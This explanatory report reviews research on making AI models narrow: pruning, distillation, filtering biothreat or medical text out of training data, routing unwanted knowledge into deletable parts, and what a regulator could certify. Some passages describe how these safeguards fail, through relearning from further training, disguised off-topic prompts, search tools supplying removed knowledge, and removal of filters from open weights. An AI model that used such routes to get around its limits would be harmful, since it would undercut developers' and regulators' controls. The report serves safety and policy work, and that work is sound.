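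One way to make a narrow model is to train a broad network and then remove whatever the narrow task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much the network's average error on the narrow task changed when they switched that neuron off. They then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons and briefly retrained the rest.

In networks that had learned two separate groups of puzzle tasks, the skills often shared neurons, which made it hard to remove one skill and keep the other. Even after the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, they could often recover part of the unwanted one. The overlap varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting point, so a method that worked on one network might fail on another.

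The researchers got better results by adding a penalty during extra training on the wanted task. The penalty adds up the overall size of each neuron's weights, √(Σ*w*²), across all neurons. This tends to shrink whole neurons to zero instead of making every weight a little smaller. The researchers could then prune further, and the unwanted skill didn't come back at any level of pruning. This is the best evidence in the paper that a developer can truly narrow a network, though the network was very small.

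### Pruning compared with distillation

Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with distillation on more realistic tasks. The first was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy, starting from a general network that recognised all ten digits. Pruning reached the target with fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could consistently produce networks with fewer than 25 neurons in their hidden layers.

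They then tried to make a small language model that was good only at predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and compared the pruned models with models trained from scratch or trained to copy a larger Llama model. Pruning again did better for a given model size and amount of data, though they call this finding tentative because they didn't fully tune every method.

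Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the lowest-scoring parts, after moderate retraining. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of "Python neurons" that a developer could keep while discarding the rest.

Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python, and they list this among the paper's limitations. Pruning produced a small model that was good at Python, but nobody checked whether it had also become bad at chemistry or persuasion, and its smaller size alone doesn't show that it had.

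Lee and colleagues' results suggest that distillation may be the better choice for a regulator, even though pruning is more efficient. A pruned model keeps weights from the general model, which may still hold traces of other skills. A distilled model starts from random weights and learns only from its teacher's outputs. No one seems to have directly compared how much unwanted ability remains after each method. That comparison would be more useful for regulation than another test of efficiency.

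### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer can avoid having to remove knowledge from a model if the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion word fragments. Training each model takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, a small fraction of what leading models use.

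Their filter first searched every document for words from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage. In the strictest version, the researchers removed the rest, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a small classifier re-examined the suspicious documents in the last stage of training and let harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the total compute.

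On one version of a test of hazardous biology, the filtered models had to judge each possible answer on its own, and they did no better than chance. On a multiple-choice version, they did worse than an unfiltered model but still got some questions right. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The protection also lasted much longer than unlearning does. It held through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million word fragments of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a modest amount, about 0.06% as much text as the model originally trained on. They think good data on truly dangerous subjects would be harder to obtain than computing power, but they didn't test this.

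A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous material, helped with this, but none of the defences withstood every test. Filtering also removes facts much better than it removes tendencies, because a model can learn to be rude or deceptive from many kinds of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

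The experiment used text-only models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and it measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. It still provides better evidence than most work on narrowing, because the researchers tried hard to break their own method. Its results are also consistent with those from withholding virus data from Evo 2.

Rathi and Radford have since made filtering more precise by blocking individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They tried to stop a model from learning medicine while still letting it learn biology. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in compute. The gap grew as the models got larger, which is encouraging because most safeguards have to work on models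 far bigger than researchers can afford to test. The filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams. Compared with an unfiltered model, it did slightly worse on biology and about the same on other subjects.

Filters make mistakes, though. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues note in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that when O'Brien's classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A less sensitive setting would remove less harmless text but miss more hazardous documents. The paper's method instead reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. During training, documents labelled as being on that subject can change only this part, which the developer deletes at the end. What the model learns from unlabelled documents on the subject also tends to end up there, so labelling mistakes do less damage.

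They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million word fragments of further training to relearn biology, compared with 13 million after standard unlearning. Simple filtering did about as well on this measure, at 85 to 92 million. The new method preserved more of the model's other knowledge for a given amount of forgetting, but training took about 6% more compute.

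### Whether narrow products need general models

Filtering a general model's training data removes some of its knowledge but leaves it general. A model trained without medical data can still write code and plan a journey. To make a model narrow this way, a developer would have to leave out nearly all the data except what covers the one task, and Michaud's puzzle suggests that some skills can't be learned from what remains.

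Pruning and distillation avoid that difficulty, but both start from a trained general model. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, similarly proposed starting with a powerful general learner. He would strip it down to the ability to learn, then teach each copy only what its job required, which could be proving theorems or designing aircraft.

General models are useful even for building the filters. O'Brien and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compile their list of suspicious words, and Rathi and Radford used Anthropic's Claude models to help label medical text.

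How much this matters for a ban depends on the product. Systems for driving, weather forecasting and protein structure don't seem to need to be built from a general model, but language products probably do, at least for now. If a law stopped new training, language products would improve more slowly, because a distilled model usually can't do much better than its teacher at the teacher's own task.

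Michaud and colleagues think that whether narrow models can eventually match general ones depends on what general ability is. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should eventually be able to extract one and get a specialist that is just as good. If its ability comes from a single method of reasoning that it applies to everything, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be very hard to make. Their own results are mixed, since they could isolate one skill in a tiny network but not in a language model.

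### What a regulator could certify

If a company runs a product on its own computers, a regulator could certify the product's narrow interface. The certificate would state how often the product refuses requests outside its job. If an inspector sends 3,000 off-topic questions and the product refuses them all, the true failure rate for questions of that kind is probably below 0.1%, because a product that failed 0.1% of the time would pass the test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). But if users send a million such questions a year, as many as 1,000 could still get through. The test would also have to include disguised questions, which made a large difference in Lei's experiment, and the inspector would have to repeat it whenever the company changed the model.

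A regulator could realistically certify the model itself if the developer trained it from scratch on one kind of data, because an inspector can examine that data, as the draft treaty's inspectors would for a weather model. For a model that started out general, a regulator could at most certify that it lacks knowledge of a named subject, and that this gap remains after a stated amount of further training. The inspector would need the weights to check this, since testing only the model's answers can miss knowledge it still contains. The certificate would also have to list the tools the model may use, because a search engine can supply whatever the developer left out.

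No regulator could yet certify that a language model can do only one task. None of these experiments reduced a model to a single task, and few measured whether they had. A company that fine-tunes an open model to rank job applicants and gives customers the weights therefore could not get that certification. Its customers could remove the instructions and filters, and the underlying model would still be general.
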